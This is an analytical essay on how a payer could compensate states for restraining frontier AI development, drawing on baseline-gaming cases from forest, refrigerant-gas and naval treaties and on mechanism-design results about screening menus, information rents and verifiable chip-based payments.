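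Claims about the American lead over China vary much more than such tests might suggest. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people said two years, CBS News reported. The measured estimates are mostly shorter:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, in data that ran to about December 2025.
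- CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.
- DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.
- Stanford's AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

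Much of the disagreement could come from differences in method. Developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways of dealing with this. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scored 105 in December. The gap is eleven months if an analyst compares the Chinese model with the January one, and five if the comparison is with the July one. A smooth line through the American scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the gap eight months.

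A small difference in score can also take many months to close, so the 2.7% and the eight months are not necessarily in conflict.

Trump did not explain how he measured the lead. He may have had unreleased American models or computing capacity in mind, and the gap may have grown since the spring, as CFR thought possible. The estimates from DeepSeek and the American government each suit the side that produced them, but there is no evidence that either adjusted its result. A negotiating state would not need to invent a figure, because it could choose among published estimates ranging from three to eight months.

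### Does a demonstration settle the matter?

The crudest bluffs would fail if other states offered compensation only for abilities that outsiders could test. If a state claimed to have a frontier model but could produce only a mediocre one, testers would find out within days.

A good demonstration would still leave doubt about who built the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and modify those models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. A state with no training programme could therefore show testers a model close to the frontier and claim to have built it.

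The payer can test that story against the state's hardware, since a country without enough chips to train such a model probably didn't train it. But the state may say it rented computers abroad, and the payer would then need the rental records.

Claims about hardware can be hard to settle even when the model is real. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Testing what the model can do would not reveal which chips it was trained on, so the newsletter techbuzzchina had to use technical papers and supply-chain data to assess whether the claim was plausible in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

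A state may also claim to have a better system that it has not released. Testers can settle the question if the state lets them in. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the state may be bluffing or may be guarding commercial and military secrets.

The larger difficulty is that the payer is buying the state's future restraint. A poor model today does not prove that the state would stay behind. Finke notes that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes twelve months. A rich government that has power, chip supplies and a cleared site, but no such data centre now, could have one by the end of next year. A good model also does not show that the state wants to pay for the next one.

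The state with the weak programme in the worked example could therefore tell the truth about everything a payer can measure. It might have a working 200 MW data centre and a respectable model, and let inspectors examine both. It would still lose only 2 by holding back, because it had no plan to go further. It could pass for a state with a strong programme and ask for 10 just by announcing a gigawatt site, referring to a better model in the laboratory, and saying it was determined to reach the frontier.

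## What happened in other schemes that paid for restraint against a baseline?

A payer that distrusts a state's announcements could instead pay it for doing less than a baseline level of activity. Someone still has to choose that baseline. Governments have set baselines for forests, industrial gases and battleships, and each time the party that had to hold back stood to gain from a high baseline.

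### Norway and Guyana's forest

In late 2006 Guyana's president, Bharrat Jagdeo, suggested that his country might protect almost all of its rainforest if others made it worthwhile. The forest covers about 80% of Guyana and is roughly the size of England, and people had cut down very little of it. "I'm not a mercenary, this is not blackmail," he said the following year, as quoted in Mongabay's *Guyana’s forests offered as massive carbon offset* (2007).

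The value of the offer depended on what would happen to the forest without a deal. *A Low-Carbon Development Strategy* (2010), from Guyana's Office of the President, drew on an assessment by the consultants McKinsey and estimated that the country could most likely earn $580 million a year by harvesting the forest and putting the land to its most profitable use. According to the Center for Global Development, a government report based on McKinsey's analysis warned that deforestation could rise from under 0.3% of the forest a year to over 4%. Under a purely historical baseline, a country that had left its forest alone would have almost no reduction in deforestation to sell. Guyana argued that its baseline should instead follow what an economically rational country would do.

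The Norwegian officials who negotiated with Guyana did not believe the projection. Per Fredrik Pharo, deputy head of Norway's forest and climate programme, called the McKinsey scenario "illustrative but totally unrealistic" in an interview for a University of Oslo thesis described in REDD-Monitor's *It's a mystery why we chose Guyana* (2013).

The two countries signed a deal in November 2009 that used a formula instead. Their *Joint Concept Note on REDD+ cooperation between Guyana and Norway* (2009) set a baseline, or reference level, of 0.45% deforestation a year. This was the average of Guyana's own rate, put at 0.3%, and the rate for tropical countries that were losing forest, put at 0.6%. Each hectare of forest that Guyana saved by clearing less than the baseline counted as 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at $5 a tonne. If Guyana cleared 0.3% of 15 million hectares in a year, it would be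 credited with saving 22,500 hectares, worth about $41 million.

Neither government had good figures for past deforestation. The 0.3% figure was at the top of the range in one of Guyana's planning documents, although a UN report gave a possible rate of 0.4%. The agreement called for a proper historical record by October 2010. Kaieteur News (2011) reported that Pöyry, the consultants who compiled it, found that Guyana had cleared only about 0.02% a year in the 1990s. In the first year of the agreement the rate was 0.056%, more than double the average for the previous two decades.

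The choice of baseline made a very large difference. The table applies the 2009 prices and carbon values to a year when Guyana cleared 0.056% of 15 million hectares. It does not deduct anything for damage to standing forest.

| Baseline | Annual deforestation rate | Most the formula would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Past deforestation | 0.02% | Nothing |
| Level set in 2011 | 0.275% | $60 million |
| Level set in 2009 | 0.45% | $108 million |
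| Projection based on McKinsey's analysis | 4% | $1.1 billion |

Norway never owed sums like the last one. It had promised at most $250 million in total by 2015, and the agreement described the formula as an upper limit that Norway's payments were unlikely to reach. The $250 million limit protected Norway from much of the cost of a bad baseline, but it did not ensure that the payments produced any restraint.

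### How the terms changed, and what Norway got

Campaigners used the new data to press for a tighter deal. Global Witness' *Guyana sees three-fold increase in deforestation despite landmark deal* called the 2009 baseline unrealistically high and asked for one based on the historical record. In March 2011 the two governments lowered the baseline to 0.275%. Nearly all of this figure came from the tropical average, since half of Guyana's own deforestation rate of 0.02% added only 0.01 percentage points.

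More importantly, they also changed the terms so that payments would shrink if deforestation went above 0.056% and stop altogether at 0.1%. In *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (Stabroek News, 2011), Pharo said that this answered the critics and that rates so low were close to the margin of measurement error. Guyana won one exemption from the 0.1% ceiling, for forest cleared for a planned hydroelectric dam at Amaila Falls, though that clearing would still reduce the payments.

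Norway had paid about $150 million by the end of 2016, according to *Guyana*, by Norway's Ministry of the Environment. More than half of it was for the dam, which Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019) says was eventually scrapped. *The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* (2022) reports that Norway paid the rest of the $250 million in 2019, although Guyana's deforestation rate had exceeded 0.056% in several years. Exceeding that rate should have reduced the payments but not ended them. The Government of Guyana's *Explanatory Note 1* says that most of Norway's payments depended on performance but some did not.

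The same 2022 article argues that the high reference level suited both sides, because it all but guaranteed that Guyana would succeed and let Norway claim credit for larger avoided emissions. The way the deal came about gives this some support. Heidi Bade, who wrote the Oslo thesis, found that ministers were in a hurry to have a model agreement ready for the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. Norwegian officials went to Guyana on a fact-finding mission four months after the signing. Norway may not have looked hard at the baseline because it needed a success to announce.

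Norway says it meant to pay for more than a fall in deforestation, so it deliberately set the baseline above the past rates of countries like Guyana. If only countries that were already clearing their forests could earn money, loggers and farmers might move to the countries that were not, which hold about a fifth of the world's remaining tropical forest. In an exchange reported by REDD-Monitor, Nancy Birdsall and Jonah Busch also defended the baseline as a workable basis for paying such countries, while another commentator, Palmer, called it arbitrary and saw no change in Guyana's policies.

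The best evidence that the payments worked is Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt's 2019 paper, *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss*. They used data from other countries to estimate how much tree cover Guyana would have lost without the deal. They concluded that the programme reduced losses and that losses rose once the payments ended. Guyana disputes the later rise. Laing, a researcher quoted by Mongabay, doubts that the payments caused the earlier fall, because little of the money was spent in Guyana at the time and few payments reached the indigenous communities that control about 15% of the land.

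If Roopsind and colleagues are right, Norway's payments protected some forest even though the baseline was far too high as a forecast of deforestation. Guyana could have cleared several times as much forest and stayed under the 0.275% reference level, which may therefore have restrained it less than the cut in payments when deforestation exceeded 0.056%.

Guyana was willing to start for much less than the $580 million a year it said the forest could earn, which also gives some evidence of its reservation price. Spread over 2010 to 2015, the $250 million it accepted comes to about $42 million a year, or around 7% of that figure. The gap does not prove that the $580 million was a bluff, because Guyana hoped other donors would join and bring the total up to the full amount by around 2020.

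### Factories that made waste in order to destroy it

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories could destroy the gas and sell credits for the emissions they prevented. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes because it warms the climate so much more.

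In developing countries, the credits came from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Nineteen HFC-23 projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of the CDM's total, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. Destroying this waste gas cost less than €1 per credit, and credits sold for as much as €24 in 2008. At that price, a factory could profit by roughly €270,000 from producing and destroying one more tonne of the gas.

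The designers of the scheme foresaw the danger and limited how much HCFC-22 production could count. The limit was each plant's highest output in any of three past years, which Carbon Market Watch considered generous in *Additional information REV0186* (2010). Plants could still adjust their behaviour under this limit. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

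Some plants may also have raised the limit itself. A study by Resources for the Future (RFF), an American research institute, found that certain factories increased their HCFC production in 2001 to 2004, the years used to set the baseline, and later received too many credits. Growing sales might explain part of the increase. RFF also found that other projects received too few credits, and thought the two errors might cancel out across the scheme.

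If errors in the baselines averaged out across projects, that would be some comfort to a buyer of carbon credits, because destroying a tonne of gas at one factory is as good as destroying a tonne at another. A payer for AI restraint could not rely on the same averaging. If it overpaid a state with a weak programme by 8 and offered a state with a strong programme 8 too little, the strong programme would continue.

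The clearest case comes from Russia, where factories earned credits under a separate scheme called Joint Implementation. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined three large projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, both powerful greenhouse gases. The plants were KCKK Polymer, in the Kirov region, and HaloPolymer. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that safeguards were removed from the projects' documents in 2011 and that waste gas production then rose to unprecedented levels.

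An innocent explanation is difficult because all three projects increased the amount of gas they destroyed at the same time, and Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that production of the plants' main product did not rise to match. Busier factories would have made more of both the gas and the main product. Kollmuss still acknowledged that "we can not prove the fraud" in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, which also reports that Michael Yulkin, a Russian carbon-market specialist, rejected the criticism. Schneider declared in the paper that he sat on the board of the CDM.

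The operators knew how much waste gas their processes had to produce, but the buyers of credits did not. Because the plants did destroy the gas, an inspector who measured it accurately would have confirmed the operators' claims. Schneider and Kollmuss found the problem by comparing production before and after the rules changed. Their institute proposed putting all Joint Implementation projects under international oversight. In a broader study, *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) concluded that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably did not represent additional cuts.

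### A baseline announced in advance

Governments also limit HCFC-22 itself under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In September 2007 its members agreed, in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I*, that each developing country's baseline would be its average production and consumption in 2009 and 2010. Producers therefore had more than a year to prepare for the period that would determine future limits.

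UNEP's *Annex C* shows how much a country could gain by raising its baseline. Its production schedule freezes output at the baseline in 2013, then requires cuts of 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020, 67.5% in 2025 and nearly 100% in 2030. If a country made an extra 100 tonnes in each of the two baseline years, it could make 100 tonnes more in each of 2013 and 2014, 90 more in each of the next five years, and smaller extra amounts after that. The 200 additional tonnes would let it produce over 1,100 more by the end of 2029.

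A factory would benefit only if its government gave it part of the larger national quota and it could sell or store the extra refrigerant. A factory in the CDM might have had another reason to raise output, because more HCFC-22 meant more waste gas to destroy.

No one knows whether any producers raised output to enlarge their quotas. Higher figures for 2009 and 2010 would not prove it, since demand for refrigerants could have grown anyway. The treaty avoided this problem for developed countries by basing their limits on 1989, before it controlled these gases.

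### The battleship *Mutsu*

In November 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan and other naval powers met in Washington to limit their fleets. The Americans proposed scrapping almost every large warship still under construction. Their list included Japan's new battleship *Mutsu*, although it had entered service a few weeks earlier, according to Old Tokyo's *Imperial Japanese Navy battleship Mutsu, c. 1925*. Japan objected to scrapping the ship and kept it.

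Any rule that spares finished ships gives a navy a reason to call an unfinished one complete, and the same Old Tokyo account describes the *Mutsu* as still fitting out when the conference was called. But there is no reliable evidence that Japan deceived anyone about the ship, and Japan doesn't seem to have rushed it into service to beat the deadline. If anything, the ship was late, since a British minister told Parliament in February 1921 that it would probably be ready in the middle of that year (Hansard, 1921).

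The case does show how much can depend on which side of the line a ship falls. The American battleship *Washington* was nearly 76% complete when work stopped in February 1922. The navy used her for weapons tests and sank her as a target in 1924, according to the U.S. Navy's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*. A government that had known the rule two years earlier would have had good reason to concentrate its workers on one ship and finish it.

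### From forests and factories to AI

When payment depends on a plan, a state can raise the price by writing a bigger one. Greenpeace's *Bad Influence* objected that McKinsey's forest projections rewarded countries for overestimating future deforestation. If the payer will instead measure the activity later, the state or firm has to do more of it to raise the price, as the Russian factories apparently did. The evidence for this second response is stronger, because Norway refused to pay against Guyana's projection and so never fully tested the first.

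Measuring a period that ended before anyone expected payment removes both incentives. That works well for an activity that changes slowly. Guyana's deforestation had stayed very low for twenty years, so Norway could reasonably doubt that it was about to rise to 4%. With AI, a state that had no large data centre last year may have one next year, and a state that honestly planned to build one would be paid very little under a historical baseline. A payer would find that state's plan harder to dismiss than Pharo found McKinsey's, which would also make bluffing easier.

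Extra activity would also be more dangerous in AI than in the Russian factories. The factories destroyed the additional waste gas, which had no use except to earn credits. A state that built an extra data centre to raise its baseline could rent it out or train models on it, so the net cost would be lower than the price. If the payments later stopped, the state would still have the chips and the power supply, and the payer would have helped create the programme it wanted to prevent.

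A government can at least fine factories or shut them down. In an AI agreement, the government itself would be the seller, and it would control much of the information about what it had built. Guyana was in a similar position because it supplied the data on its own forest, but Norway could send independent auditors and compare their findings with satellite images. Satellites can't show what a state's engineers are doing with the computers it rents abroad.

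## Can a menu of offers make states reveal how serious they are?

A payer that can't trust a state's claims or its baseline can post several offers and let the state choose. Insurers do this with drivers. They can't tell who is careful, so they sell a cheap policy that leaves the driver to pay the first $1,000 of any damage, and a more expensive one that covers everything. Careful drivers expect few accidents and tend to take the cheap policy, so the insurer learns something from their choice that it would not learn from a questionnaire. Economists call this screening, which means designing offers so that each type of recipient prefers the one meant for it and reveals its type by choosing.

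For AI, each package would combine an amount of restraint with a payment. A state with a strong programme would give up a lot by accepting restraint, so it might pick a package that requires little of it. A state with a weak programme might accept deeper restraint for slightly more money.

### The conditions a menu must meet

Let q be the amount of restraint, from 0 (none) to 1 (giving up frontier AI altogether), and let t be the payment. Full restraint costs a strong-programme state 10 and a weak-programme state 2, as before. Suppose partial restraint costs proportionately less, at 10q and 2q. The payer offers one package for strong programmes, with restraint qS and payment tS, and another for weak ones, with restraint qW and payment tW. A state may also refuse both.

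| Condition | Strong programme | Weak programme |
|---|---|---|
| Participation: the payment covers the state's cost | tS − 10qS ≥ 0 | tW − 2qW ≥ 0 |
| Incentive: the state does at least as well with its own package as with the other | tS − 10qS ≥ tW − 10qW | tW − 2qW ≥ tS − 2qS |

By the revelation principle, any outcome that a bargaining procedure can produce is also available from a scheme in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. A payer therefore cannot do better than the best such scheme by using something more elaborate, such as several rounds of talks or a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain why in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. A coordinator could ask each party for its private information, work out how that party would have bargained, and carry out the result. Anyone who gained by lying to the coordinator would also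 have gained by bargaining differently. According to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the principle lets researchers look for the best arrangement within a small class instead of among all possible ones. With two types of state, the payer need only consider menus of two packages.

### A worked case

Suppose half the states have strong programmes and half have weak ones. Restraint of q, where q = 1 is full restraint, is worth 16(2q − q²) to the payer if the programme is strong and 3(2q − q²) if it is weak. Full restraint is therefore worth 16 or 3, as before, but half restraint is worth three quarters as much. This would make sense if the first cuts stopped the largest and most dangerous training runs.

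If the payer knew each state's type, it would pay only the state's cost and would buy restraint until any more was worth no more than it cost. For a strong programme at restraint level q, further restraint is worth 32(1 − q) per unit and costs 10, so the payer stops at q = 1 − 10/32 = 0.69 and pays 6.9. For a weak programme, the payer stops where 6(1 − q) = 2, at q = 0.67, and pays 1.3.

These two packages fail as a menu. A weak-programme state would gain nothing from its own, but 6.9 − 2 × 0.69 = 5.5 from the other. The payer has to redesign them:

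1. It pays the strong-programme state exactly its cost, so tS = 10qS.
2. A weak-programme state that took this package would gain 10qS − 2qS = 8qS. Its own package must leave it with the same gain, so tW = 2qW + 8qS. The 8qS is its information rent, the amount above its reservation price that stops it from posing as strong.
3. The rent does not depend on qW, so the payer has no reason to change the weak programme's restraint from 0.67.
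4. The rent does depend on qS. Each extra unit of restraint in the strong package costs the payer 10 when it meets a strong programme and 8 in rent when it meets a weak one. As the two are equally common, the payer treats the price as 18, and stops where 32(1 − q) = 18. That gives a restraint of 0.44.

The strong package therefore pays 4.4. The weak package pays 4.8, of which 1.3 covers the state's cost and 3.5 is rent. A state with a strong programme would not choose the weak package, because restraint of 0.67 would cost it 6.7, more than the 4.8 it would receive.

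| | Strong programme | Weak programme |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint and payment, types known | 0.69 for 6.9 | 0.67 for 1.3 |
| Payer's gain, types known | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Restraint and payment, best menu | 0.44 for 4.4 | 0.67 for 4.8 |
| Information rent | 0 | 3.5 |
| Payer's gain, best menu | 6.6 | −2.2 |

For each pair of states, one with a strong programme and one with a weak programme, the payer gains 4.4 instead of 8.9. The weak-programme state collects 3.5 of the difference. The remaining 1 is lost because the strong-programme state accepts less restraint than would maximise the joint gain.

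The payer loses 2.2 on every state with a weak programme. Withdrawing the weak package would raise that loss to 2.3, because those states would take the strong package instead.

Nearly all of the menu's improvement comes from buying partial restraint, and surprisingly little comes from sorting the states. If the payer offered everyone a single package of 0.47 for 4.7, both types would accept and the payer would gain 4.3 per pair, almost as much as with the menu. If the payer could buy only full restraint, its best offer would be 2, and it would gain 1 per pair and leave every strong programme running.

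That advantage disappears if partial restraint is worth only a proportional share of full restraint, 16q or 3q. The best menu is then the single price for full restraint from the ten-state example, and the payer again buys nothing from strong programmes once there are three weak ones for every four strong. With the curved values used here, the payer still buys restraint of 0.5 from strong programmes at that ratio. It buys less from them as the share of weak programmes rises, and nothing once there are eleven weak ones for every four strong.

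### Why the strong programme gives up less

A payer that wants the deepest restraint from the most dangerous programmes can't get it with packages that differ only in restraint and payment. Adding the two incentive conditions cancels the payments and leaves 8qW ≥ 8qS, so the weak programme must accept at least as much restraint as the strong one. Any extra payment large enough to persuade a strong-programme state to accept more restraint would also attract a weak-programme state, for which that restraint costs a fifth as much.

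In ordinary purchasing this pattern does little harm. A buyer who can't see its suppliers' costs orders more from the low-cost ones, which it wants to do anyway. With AI restraint, the state that gives up least by holding back is also the one whose restraint matters least. No menu can achieve even the ideal amounts in the worked case, 0.69 for strong programmes and 0.67 for weak ones, because they require slightly more restraint from the strong programmes.

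The conflict gets worse as strong programmes become more dangerous. If full restraint of a strong programme were worth 30 to the payer instead of 16, the payer would want deeper restraint from strong programmes than from weak ones, even after allowing for the rent. No menu that meets the conditions can achieve this, so the payer's best option is to offer every state the same package, restraint of 0.70 for a payment of 7.0. A payer that greatly fears strong programmes would therefore learn nothing from such a menu about which states have them.

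### Packages that states value differently

The payer can do better if a package includes something that the two types value differently. Suppose the payer adds computing time for permitted work to the strong package. The time costs the payer 2 and is worth 3 to a state with the engineers and companies to use it, but only 1 to a state with few of either. The payer can then cut the strong-programme state's cash by 3. A weak-programme state that took this package would lose 3 in cash and gain 1 in computing, so its rent falls from 3.5 to 1.5. The payer saves 1 on each strong programme and 2 on each weak one.

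This depends on the strong-programme state valuing the computing time more, but the opposite is quite possible. A state with few chips may badly need access, while one with large data centres barely needs it. In that case, adding access to the strong package would make bluffing more attractive. The payer could still pay the weak-programme state's rent in access, which would save money if the state valued the access at more than it cost to provide, but the rent would not shrink. If states could resell the access, both types would value it at the market price, so it would separate them no better than cash.

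A demand for equipment reduces a state's resources for AI, unlike an offer of computing time, which adds to them. Suppose the strong package requires the state to hand over a stock of advanced chips. A strong-programme state already owns them, and the agreement would leave many of them idle, so giving them up costs it a further 1. A weak-programme state would first have to buy them for 5. If the payer adds 1 to the payment to cover the strong-programme state's loss, the weak-programme state's gain from bluffing falls by 4. The payer can then buy restraint of 0.5 from the strong programme without paying any rent. If the chips would cost the weak-programme state at least 6.5, the payer can get the full 0.69.

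Here the state with the strong programme accepts more restraint than the state with the weak one. This is possible because the restriction in the previous section applied only to packages of restraint and money, and the chips add a burden that falls mainly on states that are bluffing.

The surrender works only if it is much cheaper for the strong-programme state than for the bluffer. A payer that refunded the market price of the chips would remove that difference. An ally could also remove it by lending the bluffer chips to hand over, unless the payer could trace who had owned them. The strong-programme state may also put its own cost of surrender far above 1, because without the chips it could not restart quickly if the payments stopped. A rich government that bought chips but never planned to train a frontier model might also pass the test, because the test identifies states that own hardware.

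### Payment that depends on a test

A menu can also make the payment depend on evidence that arrives after the state has chosen. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design such a menu for AI companies whose systems a regulator can test only from outside. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers a set of licences. Each licence caps the price the company may charge for its service, and the cap depends on how the system performs in tests. A company that knows its system breaks the rules expects poor results under every licence and would not earn back the fee, so it stays out of the market. A company with a compliant system can expect a profit.

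A payer could adapt this to restraint. Suppose a strong programme would pass a test of its best model nine times in ten, and a weak one twice in ten. The payer charges 2.25 for the test and pays 12.5 for full restraint to any state that passes. A state with a strong programme gains 2.5 if it passes, or 2.25 on average. That equals the fee, so a slightly higher payment would persuade it to take the test. A state with a weak programme gains 10.5 if it passes, but only 2.1 on average, which is less than the fee.

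The result depends on how well the test works. If a state with a weak programme could pass half the time by presenting a modified open-weight model, it would gain 3 on average by bluffing.

Singh and colleagues also prove when a menu can sort companies perfectly. The distributions of test results that count as non-compliant must form a closed and convex set. Convexity means that a company cannot turn two failing systems into a passing one by switching between them at random. Checklists often break this condition, even when each item could be enforced alone. The regulator can then tighten the rules until such mixtures fail, but some compliant companies will then fail too.

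A payer that demanded proof of chips, staff and a good AI model together might face the same choice, and any strong programme it wrongly turned away would continue. The regulatory model also assumes that companies want to enter a market the regulator controls, but a state can decline the test and keep its programme.

### When the payer has secrets too

A payer, like the state, has private information. It knows better than anyone how worried it is, and it has reason to understate this. If a state learned that its restraint was worth 16 to the payer, it might refuse an offer of 10.

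Myerson and Satterthwaite studied this problem for one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range of values it could have for the other and how likely each value is. The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale would benefit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and only then, unless an outsider contributes money or someone takes part expecting to lose.

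The Nobel Prize article explains the reason using the sale of a piano. If the seller asks for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price on the rest. The buyer has the same reason to offer slightly less than the piano is worth to him. When both do this, they miss some sales that would have benefited them both.

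Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. In one such procedure, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a value of 0.4 then asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have created a gain of 0.2.

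On these assumptions, 44% of the worthwhile sales fail. These are the least valuable sales, so only about 16% of the possible gain is lost. For all the worthwhile sales to go through, an outsider would have to contribute one sixth, which is as much as the two sides could expect to gain from trading.

The theorem does not cover every negotiation. If everyone knew that restraint was worth at least 11 to the payer and cost no state more than 10, both sides would always accept a fixed price of 10.5. Myerson and Satterthwaite also show that the result can fail when each side has only two possible values. If the seller values the good at 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale and no others.

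In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that the value of the object is independent of how much money each side has, and find that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect each side's preferences too strongly. Another version of the paper lists further exceptions from earlier research, which found that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, and that it can be fully efficient between two parties if the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party balances the budget. A market in AI restraint would have few buyers, but a fund run by states with no programmes of their own could perhaps act as the third party.

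### What bargaining between states can bring out

A government that walks away from an agreement usually doesn't end up in court, as a company that breaks a contract can. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay account for this in their study of two countries that may go to war. Either side can reject a settlement after seeing its terms, and can base that decision on what it learned about the other side during the talks. Because such talks have no standard procedure, Fey and Ramsay use the revelation principle to find results that hold for any procedure.

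They first suppose that each country knows the other's strength but not how costly the other would find a war. War can then always be avoided, because an arbitrator could divide the territory according to each side's chance of winning, and both sides would prefer that to fighting. But any arrangement that always keeps the peace must give a determined country the same expected settlement as a hesitant one, because otherwise the hesitant country would imitate the determined one, as in Fearon's model. A country can therefore gain from its determination only if there is some risk of war.

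The menu for AI restraint follows the same logic. It can separate the two types because the payer is willing to leave part of the strong programme running. If the payer insists on full restraint from everyone, the two payments must be equal to satisfy the incentive conditions, and the payer is back to offering a single price of 10.

Peace is harder to guarantee when countries are unsure of each other's strength. Suppose that only one country knows the balance of power, and that the other's chance of winning could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The informed country would need generous terms to keep the peace if it were at its strongest, so it will ask for them even when it is weak. If the two sides' combined losses from war would be less than 20% of the prize, those terms would leave the uninformed country with less than it expects from fighting, and no procedure can guarantee peace. With combined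 losses of 10%, an outsider would have to add 10% of the prize to guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay note that when the losses from war are small, the necessary subsidy can in some cases approach the value of the whole prize.

Payment for AI restraint resembles the second case, because the state's private information also determines how much the payer would suffer without a deal. But a guaranteed settlement becomes possible once failing to reach a deal would do enough harm. In the worked case, a payer that gives every state 10 for full restraint loses an average of 0.5 per state if stopping a strong programme is worth 16, but gains an average of 6.5 if it is worth 30.

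States could also sign before they know how their programmes will turn out. A payer could then offer 4.1 for restraint of 0.68, which would cover the average of the two types' costs. The payer would do almost as well as if it knew every state's type. But a state that later found it had a strong programme would lose 2.7 by staying in, and it would probably leave if it had a right to withdraw at four months' notice. Fey and Ramsay require each settlement to be acceptable when it takes effect, so they exclude bargains that depend on holding a state to a deal it regrets.

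### The temptation to reopen the deal

Under the menu in the worked example, the payer must leave a strong programme at a restraint level of 0.44, even after the state's choice has shown that the programme is strong. Raising restraint to 0.69 would cost the state another 2.5 and be worth another 3.5 to the payer, so both could gain from a second deal.

A weak-programme state that expects a second offer will choose the strong package and wait. It ends up with 6.9 for restraint that costs it 1.4, a gain of 5.5, compared with 3.5 from its own package. The payer might try to match this by adding 2 to the weak package. That package would then pay 6.8 for restraint of 0.67, which costs a strong-programme state 6.7. Strong-programme states would therefore want it too, and the choice of package would no longer reveal which states had strong programmes.

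The payer may also be tempted to cut the payment after a state has chosen. A state that chooses the weak package shows that it would have accepted 1.3, so the payer may not want to pay it 4.8. If states expect the payment to be cut, those with weak programmes will choose the strong package instead. A payer with a record of honouring such terms would have less trouble, but no payer yet has one for AI.

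To make the menu credible, a payer could write the terms into a treaty or law, or give the money to an agency with no power to change them. A later government could still reverse either arrangement, and would be under pressure to do so because keeping the terms would mean knowingly leaving a dangerous programme partly in operation when the state was willing to sell more restraint. Paying the weak-programme state in full at the start would protect its rent, but the payer would have nothing to withhold if the state cheated. Yearly instalments would let the payer withhold money from a state that cheated, but would also give the payer a chance each year to reopen the terms.

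## Would tying payments to chips, data centres and talent stop exaggeration?

A payer could base payments on what its inspectors can count instead of what states say about their plans. The simplest formula multiplies an audited quantity by a rate. Suppose inspectors find 100,000 advanced chips in the state with the strong programme and 20,000 in the state with the weak one. The payer offers 1 for every 10,000 chips that a state agrees not to use for frontier training. The strong state receives 10 and the weak state receives 2, which are their reservation prices. Neither gains anything by announcing a gigawatt site or hinting that it has a better model in the laboratory.

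A payment formula works well only if it measures something that is hard to fake, expensive to acquire just to collect the payment, and closely related to what the payer fears.

| Indicator | Hard to fake? | Costly to acquire just to be paid? | Tracks what the payer fears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, if inspectors can check serial numbers | Yes, but the owner may recover much of the price | Fairly well now, less well each year |
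| Data-centre power | Yes, for large sites | Less than chips, because a building can stand empty | Loosely |
| Past training runs | Only if full records survive | Not very, for a run the size of GPT-4's | Shows what a state could do, not what it intends |
| Talent | No | Depends on who counts as talent | Closely, but it is hard to measure |

The MIRI draft agreement already contains most of the record-keeping needed to tie payments to chips. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on arithmetic speed. Each state would register the location, type and serial numbers of its larger clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues designed these rules to enforce a ban, but a payer could use the same register. Arithmetic speed is an imperfect measure, though. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for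 running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Payment by the megawatt would reward a state for running old, inefficient chips.

Past training runs are unreliable evidence of a serious programme because they are cheap to stage. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, 10,000 of them could match GPT-4's training run in about three weeks. A state could rent the chips, train a poor model and claim payment for a large run, so the payer would have to test the model too.

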